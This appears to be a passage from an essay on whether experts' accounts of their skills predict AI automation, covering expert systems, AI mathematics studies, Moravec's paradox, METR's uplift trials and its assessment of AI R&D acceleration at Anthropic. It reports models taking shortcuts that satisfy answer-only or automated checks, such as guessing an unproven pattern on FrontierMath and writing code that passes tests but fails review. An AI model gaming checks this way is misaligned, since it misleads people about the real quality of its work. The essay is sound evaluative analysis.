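DENDRAL also supports both sides of the argument about whether a machine needs human skills. Its core was a method Lederberg had invented for listing chemical structures without repetition. Chemists don't list every possibility, so the program could find candidates that a chemist had overlooked. But the list was useful only once the program had used chemists' knowledge to shorten it. At its best, DENDRAL rivalled non-expert chemists on the kinds of compound it had rules for, and the best chemists could solve on paper many problems that were too large for it.

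The builders briefly tried another approach, in which the program would compare the predicted spectrum with the real one and adjust the molecule to reduce the difference. Newell and Simon had used this strategy in their General Problem Solver. The approach failed for molecules because a tiny change to a molecule can change its spectrum completely, so the program had no way to determine which adjustments would help. This difficulty comes from the chemistry, so a person using the same strategy would face it too.

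### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Feigenbaum called the difficulty of getting experts' knowledge into programs the *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck*. Bennett and Engelmore write in *Experience Using EMYCIN* that it plagued the development of expert systems, as such programs came to be known.

MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s for diagnosing and treating infections, stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules. *Knowledge Engineering*, an account of how the Stanford group built such programs, gives an example of a rule for identifying a rod-shaped bacterium from a patient's blood. If the bacterium doesn't take up a certain stain, lives without oxygen and probably entered through the gut, it is probably a *Bacteroides*. The program prompted the user to rate the certainty of this conclusion from 1 to 10, and the user entered 9.

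An expert suggested a rule, a programmer added it and reran old cases to check for errors, and the expert tried new cases until one failed. They repeated this cycle many times. The builders concluded that nobody could define all the knowledge at once, and that the words experts use when talking to a novice are probably inadequate for solving hard problems.

They had assumed that an expert could write each rule without looking at the others, but some experts wanted to see similar rules first, mainly because they found it hard to say how certain a conclusion was. Comparing rules let them rank the new one as more certain than some and less certain than others. This suggests that they didn't have a figure such as 9 out of 10 in mind when they diagnosed patients, and produced one only because the program required it. If so, the finished rule contained a number that was never part of the expert's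 thinking, even if that number improved the program's advice.

The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck in expert systems is an imperfect measure of what experts leave out. The first version of DENDRAL had very little memory, so its builders included only the facts they expected it to need, and new cases often exposed missing ones. A chemist could have supplied many of these immediately. Much of the early work on MYCIN also went into rewriting the program to handle new kinds of knowledge. So some of the thousands of hours of work went into putting knowledge into a form the programs could use, and nobody seems to have recorded how many went into finding out what the experts had failed to mention.

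### Pólya's advice

George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945) describes general strategies that mathematicians use, which he called heuristics, such as finding an analogy, working backwards and looking at special cases. Schoenfeld (2012) recalls reading the book early in his mathematical career and recognising strategies he used himself. AI researchers also knew the book well. A National Academy of Sciences memoir of Newell (2024) records that Pólya taught him at Stanford.

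Newell summed up Pólya's influence on AI as "Polya revered and Polya ignored". AI researchers thought his ideas wise but too informal to build on, and none had seriously tried to use them. Teachers had tried, but studies in 1967 and 1973 found that students who learned the heuristics didn't carry them over to new areas of mathematics.

Schoenfeld explains both failures by saying that Pólya's descriptions are detailed enough for people to recognise a strategy in use, but not for someone new to the strategy to carry it out. For example, Schoenfeld gives three problems in which the advice to look at special cases works, but the helpful cases are different each time.

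| Problem | Special cases that help | What they reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Find a formula for 1/2! + 2/3! + … + n/(n+1)! | n = 1, 2, 3, which give 1/2, 5/6 and 23/24 | The sum is 1 − 1/(n+1)! |
| Compare the roots of a polynomial with those of the same polynomial with its coefficients in reverse order | Polynomials that are easy to factor, such as (2x + 1)(x + 4)(3x − 2) | Each root of one is 1 divided by a root of the other |
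| Each number in a sequence is the average of the two before it. Where does the sequence end up? | Starting with 0 and 1 | It approaches 2/3, or two-thirds of the way from the first number to the second |

Trying n = 1, 2, 3 on the polynomials could waste a lot of time. "Look at special cases" therefore covers at least three strategies, each with its own conditions for use, and Schoenfeld thinks one could easily find a dozen more. He expects that almost all of Pólya's heuristics also cover several strategies. He cites evidence, including his own, that students can learn these more specific strategies.

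Pólya's account seems to have been accurate, since mathematicians recognised themselves in it, but it left out far too much detail. Mathematicians may not notice this because they already know which cases to try. Students had much the same trouble with it as programmers did, so the missing detail can't have been something that only machines need. Breaking the heuristics up into a hundred specific strategies also creates a new difficulty, because choosing between them takes knowledge that even the longer list may leave out.

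### A prover that works like a mathematician

Mohan Ganesalingam and the mathematician Timothy Gowers went further than most in trying to program human reasoning. They barred their theorem-proving program from doing anything a good mathematician wouldn't do, so it couldn't use a computer's speed to run large searches. It also had to write up its steps in ordinary mathematical prose, in the order it took them, which ruled out finding a proof mechanically and making it look human afterwards. Existing programs could already solve the same elementary problems, but Ganesalingam and Gowers wanted to make themselves work out how people solve them.

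A discussion of a program that Raymond Reiter wrote in the 1970s shows how much there is to work out. The program's test problem concerned a group, which is a set whose elements can be multiplied together and each have an inverse that undoes them. A collection S of elements has the property that if x and y are in S, so is x multiplied by the inverse of y. The task is to prove that S contains the inverse of each of its elements.

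Reiter's program took an element b and looked for an x and y that would produce the inverse of b. It tried b for both, which meant proving an equation that is generally false. A test on a small example showed this, so the program went back and tried something else. A mathematician would see without an example that the equation is false. She might also notice that b is the only element she has, so she can only use it for both x and y. This shows that the identity (the group's equivalent of the number 1) is in S. Using the identity for x and b for y then gives the inverse of b.

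Ganesalingam and Gowers draw several techniques from the comparison. One is to begin with the hardest condition when an object has to meet several. Another is to simplify a statement before deciding whether it is likely to be true. A third is to apply a fact that seems essential if there is only one way to apply it, even if the benefit isn't clear yet. Mathematicians would probably accept all of this as a description of what they do, but few would think to mention it. They would say that the next step was obvious, which doesn't help a programmer.

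The prover's success shows that an account of this kind can be complete enough to run as a program, at least for easy problems. Ganesalingam and Gowers deliberately dealt only with problems that a good mathematician solves without backtracking, and they did not let the program backtrack. They accept that people search and backtrack on difficult problems, but they put off the question of how this differs from the kinds of search that people would never do. Their account therefore does not cover the part that mathematicians most often call hard.

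It was also two people's account of how mathematicians think, so it might have been wrong about other mathematicians and still worked. A program that succeeds with a set of techniques shows that those techniques are enough to solve its problems, but people may solve them with different ones.

Ganesalingam and Gowers thought that copying people would be useful in the long run. They considered it highly plausible that designing a program to find complicated proofs, with problems nested inside problems, would require a deep understanding of how people control their searches. This looked reasonable in 2013, but it now looks doubtful because the designers of later systems got much further without that understanding.

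### Learning without being told

Developers can train a modern language model to do mathematics without telling it how. They first train it to predict text, including much published mathematics. Many then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many problems, a checker marks the answers, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. The developers don't need to know which steps those were. The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck therefore matters much less if examples of the work exist or someone can check the results.

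*Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, 2025) compares OpenAI's o3-mini model with mathematicians. Fourteen mathematicians studied 29 records of the model's reasoning on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with answers that a computer can check. The model had answered correctly in 13 of the 29.

The mathematicians all found the model extremely knowledgeable. On about two-thirds of the problems, they gave it at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant results, even where the problem's author had tried to hide which results were relevant. It reasoned informally, and ran quick experiments and wrote code when that helped. They also thought it lacked creativity and tended to try a few of its usual ideas and then get stuck. About 75% of the records contained something made up, often a misremembered formula.

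On one FrontierMath problem, the model correctly guessed a general pattern and used it to get the right answer without trying to prove the pattern. A mathematician's account of the problem would have listed the proof as essential, but the model didn't need one because FrontierMath checked only the answer. A substantial minority of the model's correct answers involved some shortcut of this kind. If the task had been to publish a theorem, the model would have failed because it had no proof.

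The mathematicians disagreed about how human the model's reasoning was, and their ratings varied from one problem to another. Even if they had all found it very human, this would be poor evidence that mathematics has to be done in a human way, because the model may have picked up human methods just by learning from text that people wrote. Ho and colleagues contrast it with AlphaProof, which learned largely from artificially generated data, and they expect later models to resemble mathematicians less as such data becomes more common. The records may also misrepresent how the model reached its answers, as a person's report can. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but didn't investigate it.

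Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a later study that the model's developer, xAI, paid for, found a similar mixture of strengths in another model. Grok 4 was good at long calculations and at searching the literature. It relied on background knowledge and tended to work through low-level detail. A mathematician might need a clever idea to avoid a calculation too long to do by hand, but a machine may be able to do the calculation without needing the idea.

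Both models are now old, so we can infer little from their weaknesses about what current systems can do. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. These figures are self-reports too. Some of the increase may come from mathematicians growing more willing to admit using AI, and authors may credit it too much or too little. But if even some of these reports are accurate, AI systems are contributing to mathematical research although nobody has written down a full account of how mathematicians do it.

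Trained systems may or may not need the same abilities as humans. A model trained on millions of pages of proofs may have acquired something that serves the same purpose as mathematical intuition, without anyone having described it first. So the success of trained systems is strong evidence that people don't need to describe a skill before building a machine that does the work, but much weaker evidence that the machine doesn't need the skill.

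### Moravec's paradox

People's reports of which skills are hard may be no better a guide to which are hard for machines. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. The idea that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa, became known as *Moravec's paradox*.

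Moravec argued that seeing and moving feel easy because they rely on brain machinery that evolved over a billion years and works mostly unconsciously. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are bad at it and find it hard. On this view, a feeling of effort shows how well the human brain suits a task and reveals little about the task itself. The same would apply to skills that have become automatic, which a researcher may call trivial only because they no longer take her effort.

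The computer scientist Narayanan objects in a January 2026 essay, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would compare how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for machines. Narayanan thinks the pattern appears because AI researchers talk only about the tasks they find interesting. They ignore countless tasks that are easy for both, such as playing noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices.

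A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, of which 100 are easy for both people and machines, 100 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people, and 100 are easy only for machines. Knowing how hard a task is for people then doesn't help predict how hard it is for machines. But someone who looks only at the last two groups will find that every task that is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa.

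Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox, since reasoning may depend on the older abilities rather than being a separate skill that machines can learn without them. He points out that computer vision, once a standard example of the paradox, improved dramatically around 2012 and 2013, using ideas that mostly predated Moravec's book. Vision had been hard for machines partly because nobody had yet used suitable hardware to train systems based on those ideas.

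These are good reasons to stop using the paradox to predict what AI will do next, but they don't show that tasks are hard for machines in the same order as they are for people. In early 2025, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reported that o3-mini could solve 32% of FrontierMath problems with a programming tool. Yet its author hadn't seen the model solve a single recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A mathematician in Ho and colleagues' study likewise suggested that an olympiad problem for 13-year-olds might be harder for AI than an advanced calculation about curves, because the olympiad problem needs a new idea.

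Models have also struggled with simple arithmetic problems for reasons that an account of human arithmetic would not have predicted. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a problem in which someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are rather small. The answer is 190, because small kiwis still count. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that all the models they tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this, though newer models may have overcome the weakness. Few people would list ignoring the size of the kiwis as a skill that arithmetic requires.

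Narayanan suggests it is more useful to look at the available feedback and the limits of human knowledge. AI improves quickly where it can get immediate, accurate feedback on millions of attempts, as in chess, and slowly where nobody can provide it, as with legal arguments. It is also limited by what people know, as in medicine. These limits apply to people as well. He thinks open-ended scientific research remains unsolved largely for such reasons. The later progress in mathematics doesn't clearly contradict him, because mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for real-world results.

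A report that something is hard or trivial is therefore most useful if it comes with a reason.

| Why a researcher finds it hard or trivial | What it suggests about a machine |
|---|---|
| Hard because there is too much to remember or calculate | Probably easier for a machine |
| Hard because it takes years of reading | Easier if the knowledge is in writing, less so if people pass it on by working together |
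| Hard because nobody can tell for years whether a choice was right | Probably hard for a machine too, unless it can find a quicker test |
| Hard because there are too many options and few clues | Hard unless the machine can search them all or has learned better clues |
| Trivial because she has done it a thousand times | Very little |
| Trivial because a quick test shows whether it worked | Probably easier, since a machine can practise against the same test |

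A common claim is that choosing research problems is hard and writing the code is routine. Whether this applies to a machine depends on why it is true for a human researcher. If choosing is hard because a researcher sees the results of only a few dozen projects in her career, a machine that could learn from the records of thousands might do better. If it is hard because a project's value becomes clear only after ten years, those records would be mostly out of date, and the machine would have to wait too. Writing the code may be routine because she can run it and see at once whether it works, which would also make coding a good task to train a machine on. But if it is routine only because of her long experience, a forecaster can't infer that it will be easy for a machine.

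## What AI researchers say their work needs, and tests of it

When AI researchers say that ideas are hard and code is routine, they are describing both their own job and the machines that may take it over. Few experts know both. The chemists who advised DENDRAL's builders knew mass spectrometry but had little idea what a program could do. An AI researcher uses coding assistants all day and may have helped build one, so her forecasts should be better informed. But it is also harder to tell whether she is drawing on her experience of research or of recent coding assistants.

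### Three sets of interviews

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked people what their work involved and which parts of it AI would take over. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked people how much faster progress would be if AI already did all of this work. Field and colleagues asked how AI might come to automate research and what risks would follow.

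| | Owen | Forethought | Field and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published August 2024 | Interviews in March 2024 | Interviews in August and September 2025 |
| People | 8 from companies, non-profits and universities | 5 current or former employees of leading AI companies | 11 current or former employees of leading AI companies, 9 from universities, 5 others |
| Selection | Publications at leading conferences, or similar experience | The interviewers' professional contacts | Papers, workshops and contacts (25 of 182 agreed) |
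| Main finding | Planning is quick but vital, while coding and debugging take up the time | Progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, with computing power as the main limit | AI will go from assisting with code to doing research by itself, but people disagree about when |

All eight of Owen's interviewees and 17 of Field and colleagues' 25 expected coding to be automated first. The 17 expected AI to speed up people's programming, then handle parts of a project under direction, and finally run whole cycles of research. One thought the last step would be short, because a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine-learning research). The Forethought interviews can't show whether their participants agreed, because the interviewers asked them to assume that AI could do everything.

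The people who agreed had a lot in common. Field and colleagues found seven participants through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops on subjects such as deep learning for code, and ten through contacts and recommendations. The researchers also asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them. But people who have written about AI automating research have probably read the same scenarios, in which coding is usually automated first. Field also sorted the answers into themes without a second coder, so the figure of 17 depends on one person's view of which answers were similar.

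The researchers at leading companies were less sceptical about explosive growth than the academics. They may have seen better models than the public had. They may also have joined these companies because they already expected rapid progress.

### Where engineering ends

Owen showed his interviewees two tasks from AI tests then under development and asked what it would mean if AI could do them on its own. One task was to change how a language model relates the words in a text to each other, then retrain and test it. The change was to a "sparse" method, which saves computing by skipping many pairs of words. One researcher, who had spent at least a month on similar variations, said an AI that could do this would automate work that took up 60% of their time. Another said it would save hours or days in a project of several months.

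Six of the eight researchers thought that AI capable of these tasks could automate a substantial part of AI research, while two said their work depended on more open-ended problems. Both groups may have been right about their own jobs. People who agree that engineering comes first can still disagree about how much of research would be left.

The other task was to fix a fault in code that runs on graphics chips. The researcher who had expected the smaller saving said that with the hardest faults, the code runs without an error message but produces mathematically wrong results. Noticing this takes judgement, which people usually count as part of having ideas rather than engineering. One of Forethought's interviewees said that a "bug" could even include an experiment whose results revealed that its designer had been confused about the question. If so, an AI that removed all the bugs would also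 need to be good at asking questions.

Unreliable agents also make engineering harder to separate from the rest of research. One of Owen's interviewees imagined asking an agent to try a method from a paper and being told that the method had failed. The researcher wouldn't know whether the method was bad or the agent had made a mistake. If she has to repeat the work to find out, the agent could still save her little time, even if it gets most of the engineering right.

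Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much researchers would gain from choosing experiments better. One called choosing experiments a crucial skill, but thought that many people already had it and that noise in the data limited how good anyone could become. If results vary more between runs of the same training method than between two different methods, a single comparison can't reliably show which method is better. Another interviewee thought that a few experiments probably produce most of the value. If one experiment in a hundred were worth 50 and the rest 0.5 each, someone who could recognise the best one in advance would get about half the total value from 1% of the experiments.

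These are different beliefs about research, and more interviews won't show which is correct. Forethought's interviewers did at least ask about real projects. Each person took one that had lasted at least a month and estimated how much faster it would have gone if each employee had been replaced with 30 AI copies that thought 30 times as fast. This is similar to the critical decision method, except that nobody could remember working under those conditions. Although the company would have had 900 times as much mental work, the interviewees estimated a speed-up of at most 20 times, mainly because experiments would have to wait for computing power.

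### Testing the choice of the next step

Anthropic tried to measure research taste in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone on a detour, asked its models what to do next, and had a model judge each answer against what the researcher had done. The judge preferred the AI's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. For 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the AI's step only about 20% of the time.

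With 129 moments, chance alone could shift either of the first two figures by eight or nine percentage points, so the 51% can't be distinguished from a coin toss. The 64% is better than a coin toss, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview had better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when they had done badly.

Suppose a researcher and a model are equally good, and the quality of each one's next step varies at random between 0 and 100. If we keep only the moments when the researcher scored below 50, the model will beat her 75% of the time. If we keep only those when she scored above 50, it will beat her 25% of the time. Anthropic's figures of 64% and about 20% are both lower, which would make the model a little worse than the researchers. The expected figures depend on how bad a step has to be to count as a detour, but selecting moments this way will always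 favour the model on detours and the researcher on strong moves.

The results also don't show that researchers should take the model's advice. According to the judge, a researcher who always followed Mythos Preview would have done better at about 83 of the 129 detours but worse at about 100 of the 127 strong moments. To benefit, she would need to know when she was about to go wrong. People identify detours mostly in hindsight, and even a sensible decision can lead to a detour.

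A model used as the judge may also be biased toward suggestions that resemble its own or sound more systematic. A suggestion can look better than what the researcher did and still lead nowhere, and the only way to find out is to try it. Both models were tested on the same detours, so the improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone. It suggests that the later model was better at avoiding the kind of mistakes people had made, unless the judge was biased toward that model's style.

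Every moment in the test came from a project that somebody had already decided to do. The test therefore covers choosing a next step, which is one part of research taste, but not choosing the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal has the same gap.

### When agents do the whole project

A test of separate steps can miss errors that build up over a project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents couldn't have learned the answers from the papers, since neither had been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

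This is what the interviewees' theory would predict, and it is better evidence than their agreement because the agents tried to do the work. But there were only two projects, and a rejection doesn't show which skill the agents lacked. They could have chosen the wrong experiments, misread the results or failed to notice that a result was too good to be true.

The authors knew their papers better than anyone, so they could spot faults that other reviewers would miss. They had also spent months on their own answers, and might have been hard on different ones. A fairer comparison would mix the agents' papers with attempts by graduate students given the same questions and the same amount of time, without telling the authors which were which. Even then, the agents would start from questions that people had already judged worth asking.

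### How developers misjudged their own speed

In 2025 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, tested how well software developers estimate their own *uplift*, which is how much faster or more productive they are with AI than without it. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in established open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

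Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains the procedure. Developers chose tasks of an hour or two from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers recorded their screens, reported how long they had spent, and after each task with AI estimated how much time AI had saved.

Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

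Doing the work hardly changed the developers' estimate, so they may have been reporting what they already believed about AI. METR's data also allow the comparison with outsiders that Nisbett and Wilson made. Experts in economics predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%. The developers' estimate was more accurate, but it had been nearly as accurate before they started. Knowing their own projects seems to have made them more cautious, but they learned little about AI's effect from using it on the tasks.

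They may also have confused time with effort. Waiting for an answer is less tiring than writing code, so an hour with AI could feel shorter. In a discussion of *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls having lost much of the benefit of AI in the past by opening social media while a prompt ran and staying too long, though this happened much less during the trial. METR's estimate of one developer's speed-up ranged from −200% to 40%. A range this wide can't show whether any one developer misjudged their speed-up, so the evidence of misjudgement comes from the group.

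METR calls the result a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old, and they knew their projects so well that AI could help them less than it might help a newcomer. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how much AI speeds people up now, but it still shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether a tool makes them faster or slower.

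The trial also bears on the claim that coding is routine. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) says that when METR gave an AI agent a few of the same tasks to do alone, its code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed manual review. Reviewers evidently wanted something that the tests didn't measure. A developer who called such a task routine may have been thinking only of the part that the tests covered.

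METR repeated the experiment with newer tools. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's conclusion that developers were probably getting more of a speed-up from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that selection effects made its data only very weak evidence of how much more. Developers who gain most from AI might refuse to join a trial that sometimes forbids it, or might keep the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial, which would then underestimate the benefit.

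METR based its conclusion that the speed-up had grown partly on conversations with participants, which the 2025 trial had shown can be misleading. The conclusion is still plausible because the tools had improved a great deal. But as the tools become more useful, fewer people are willing to work without them, which makes participants' accounts harder to check.

### Estimates from Anthropic's staff

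AI companies can survey more people than METR could recruit, but usually without a comparison group. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes an August 2025 study in which Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, conducted 53 interviews and examined records of how staff used its coding tool. The engineers reported getting more done, but said they could fully hand over no more than 20% of their tasks, mainly the tedious ones. In a later poll of 130 staff, the median estimate of uplift was about four times, which Anthropic thinks is too high.

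A person can overstate how much AI helped without misremembering anything. Suppose a researcher would have drawn two charts by hand, but AI makes charts so easy to produce that she asks for ten. She could fairly say that AI made her five times as productive at drawing charts, even if the project needed only two. People may also leave out the time they spent checking AI's work, or think of the tasks where it helped most.

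METR (2026) thought that a staff survey Anthropic had cited in a February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the sample size, the level of detail in the questions, the way Anthropic had framed them, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* how much the report depended on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including the survey itself.

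Work records don't depend on memory, but they still need interpreting. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several standard economic models to estimate what this meant for research as a whole. Every model gave an uplift of more than two times from coding agents alone, but others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

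In one common type of economic model, if coding accounts for a share *a* of the value of research and everything else stays the same, multiplying the amount of code by 8 multiplies output by 8ᵃ. If *a* is one half, output is about 2.8 times as high, and if *a* is one third, it doubles. This assumes that every line is equally useful. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the amount of useful code has grown only fourfold, and output doubles when *a* is one half.

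Kwa openly states the assumption about equal quality and length. The calculation also depends on the value of *a*, and the share of hours people spend on coding may be a poor estimate of it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, which let METR compare staff estimates with other evidence. The blogger thezvi, who quotes METR's account at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the data included test scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, code volumes and surveys of uplift by team. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which left out some particularly sensitive topics.

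METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The most important evidence it could publish came from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines scores on many tests. Models' scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

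The staff's own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figure came from informal Slack polls and interviews. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity isn't the same as the whole company's speed.

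The two figures could both be right. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and made no difference to the rest, the whole job would go about twice as fast. But the same poll result would fit many other overall speedups, depending on how much of the work AI helped with and how much people exaggerated. METR said the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. This evidence is fairly weak, since it would probably have been consistent with a speedup of 1.5 or 3 times as well.

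Staff accounts may have mattered more when METR considered why progress had sped up, because test scores can't show the cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. METR also thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Separating AI's contribution from that of better methods or more staff requires estimating how the work would have gone without AI, and people are bad at judging this even for a task of an hour or two.

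Outsiders can't tell how METR weighed the evidence, because Anthropic removed so much of it from METR's report of about 100 pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other companies to go faster.

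Readers therefore have to trust METR's account of the evidence, much as a forecaster has to trust a researcher's account of her work. There is some reason to trust METR. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. McCandlish says many of METR's conclusions match his own. Anthropic's view counts for less than an outsider's would, especially as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

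METR's estimate is higher than the ones Anthropic had published. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private report's main indicators. The public statement was accurate, but most readers would not have guessed that the figure was so close to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

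In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical document released with a new model) still reported no sustained twofold acceleration. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. The two figures differ less than they appear to, since 1.7 is well inside METR's confidence interval. But METR's assessment is newer and uses more data, so it should replace the September finding as the best available estimate.

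METR's estimate mostly concerns tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it shows little about whether AI has acquired the judgement that researchers say is the hard part. METR also warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive, and that the index may sometimes understate real-world improvements.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and less through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this would change soon. This fits the order that interviewees in the earlier studies expected, but it is again what researchers say about their own work. METR's findings fit less well with those of Forethought, whose interviewees named computing power as the main limit on a company with 900 times as much mental work. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of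 computing power for experiments would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. Anthropic is nowhere near the conditions in Forethought's scenario, so it may not have reached that limit yet. METR also said that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it was not confident in its current view.

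## Forecasts built on researchers' accounts

Most forecasters have much less to go on than METR had at Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, they mainly extend past trends. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays from 2024, extended the growth in effective computing power to the point where AI could do research. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario, extended the trend in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. Forecasters still have to decide what point on a trend means AI can do research, and that depends on what they think research involves.

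Errors in researchers' accounts enter the forecast at this point. Their effect depends on whether the forecaster wants to know when AI could do all of the work or how much faster the work goes when AI does part of it.

### When every skill is required

If AI can't do the whole job until it has every skill the job requires, the date depends only on the last skill to arrive. With *t*₁ as the date for the first skill, *t*₂ for the second and so on,

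date of full automation = max(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that AI will be able to write and run experiments in 2027, recognise false results in 2030 and have original ideas in 2036. The overall forecast can still be wrong if research requires a different set of skills.

| Skills the work really requires | Skills on the forecaster's list | True date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
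| All three | All three | 2036 | 2036 |
| All three | Experiments, false results | 2036 | 2030 |
| All three | Experiments, ideas | 2036 | 2036 |
| Experiments, false results | All three | 2030 | 2036 |
| Experiments, false results | Experiments, ideas | 2030 | 2036 |
| Experiments, false results | Experiments | 2030 | 2027 |

Leaving out a required skill can make the forecast too early, and including an unnecessary one can make it too late, but many such errors don't change the date. If the work requires all three skills, a forecaster who leaves out recognising false results still gets 2036, because having original ideas is the last of the three that AI is expected to acquire.

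In the last two rows, researchers have wrongly called original ideas essential and have never mentioned spotting false results, perhaps because they do it without effort. The forecast is at first six years too late. If the forecaster then learns that a machine can manage without original ideas and removes them from the list, the forecast becomes three years too early, because the list still omits spotting false results.

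In practice, forecasters are unsure of the dates, so the length of the list matters too. If AI has an 80% chance of acquiring each of three skills by 2030, and the chances are independent, it has a 51% chance (0.8³) of acquiring all three by then. With six skills, the chance is 26%. An interviewer could therefore make the forecast date later by dividing the same work into more skills, without learning anything new about research. The chances probably aren't independent, since the same improvements to a model tend to help with many skills at once. If all the skills were certain to arrive together, the probability would stay at 80% however long the list was.

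### When AI speeds up part of the work

Long before AI can do everything, it can make some of the work faster. Computer designers use *Amdahl's law* to calculate how much a whole program gains when one part of it speeds up, and forecasters apply the same formula to research:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

Here *a* is the share of the working time that AI takes over and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes.

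If researchers say that coding and debugging take half their time, and AI does this work ten times as fast, a forecast would cut the coding and debugging in a 100-day project from 50 days to 5. The other 50 days stay the same, so the project takes 55 days, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If coding and debugging actually take 70% of the time, the project takes 30 + 7 = 37 days, a speed-up of 2.7 times. An error of 20 percentage points in the researchers' estimate therefore makes the forecast speed-up too low by a third.

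Faster AI makes this error larger. If coding took no time, the speed-up would be 2 for a share of 0.5 and 3.3 for a share of 0.7. A forecaster who believes the share is 0.5 would also conclude that AI ten times as fast had already delivered most of the possible benefit.

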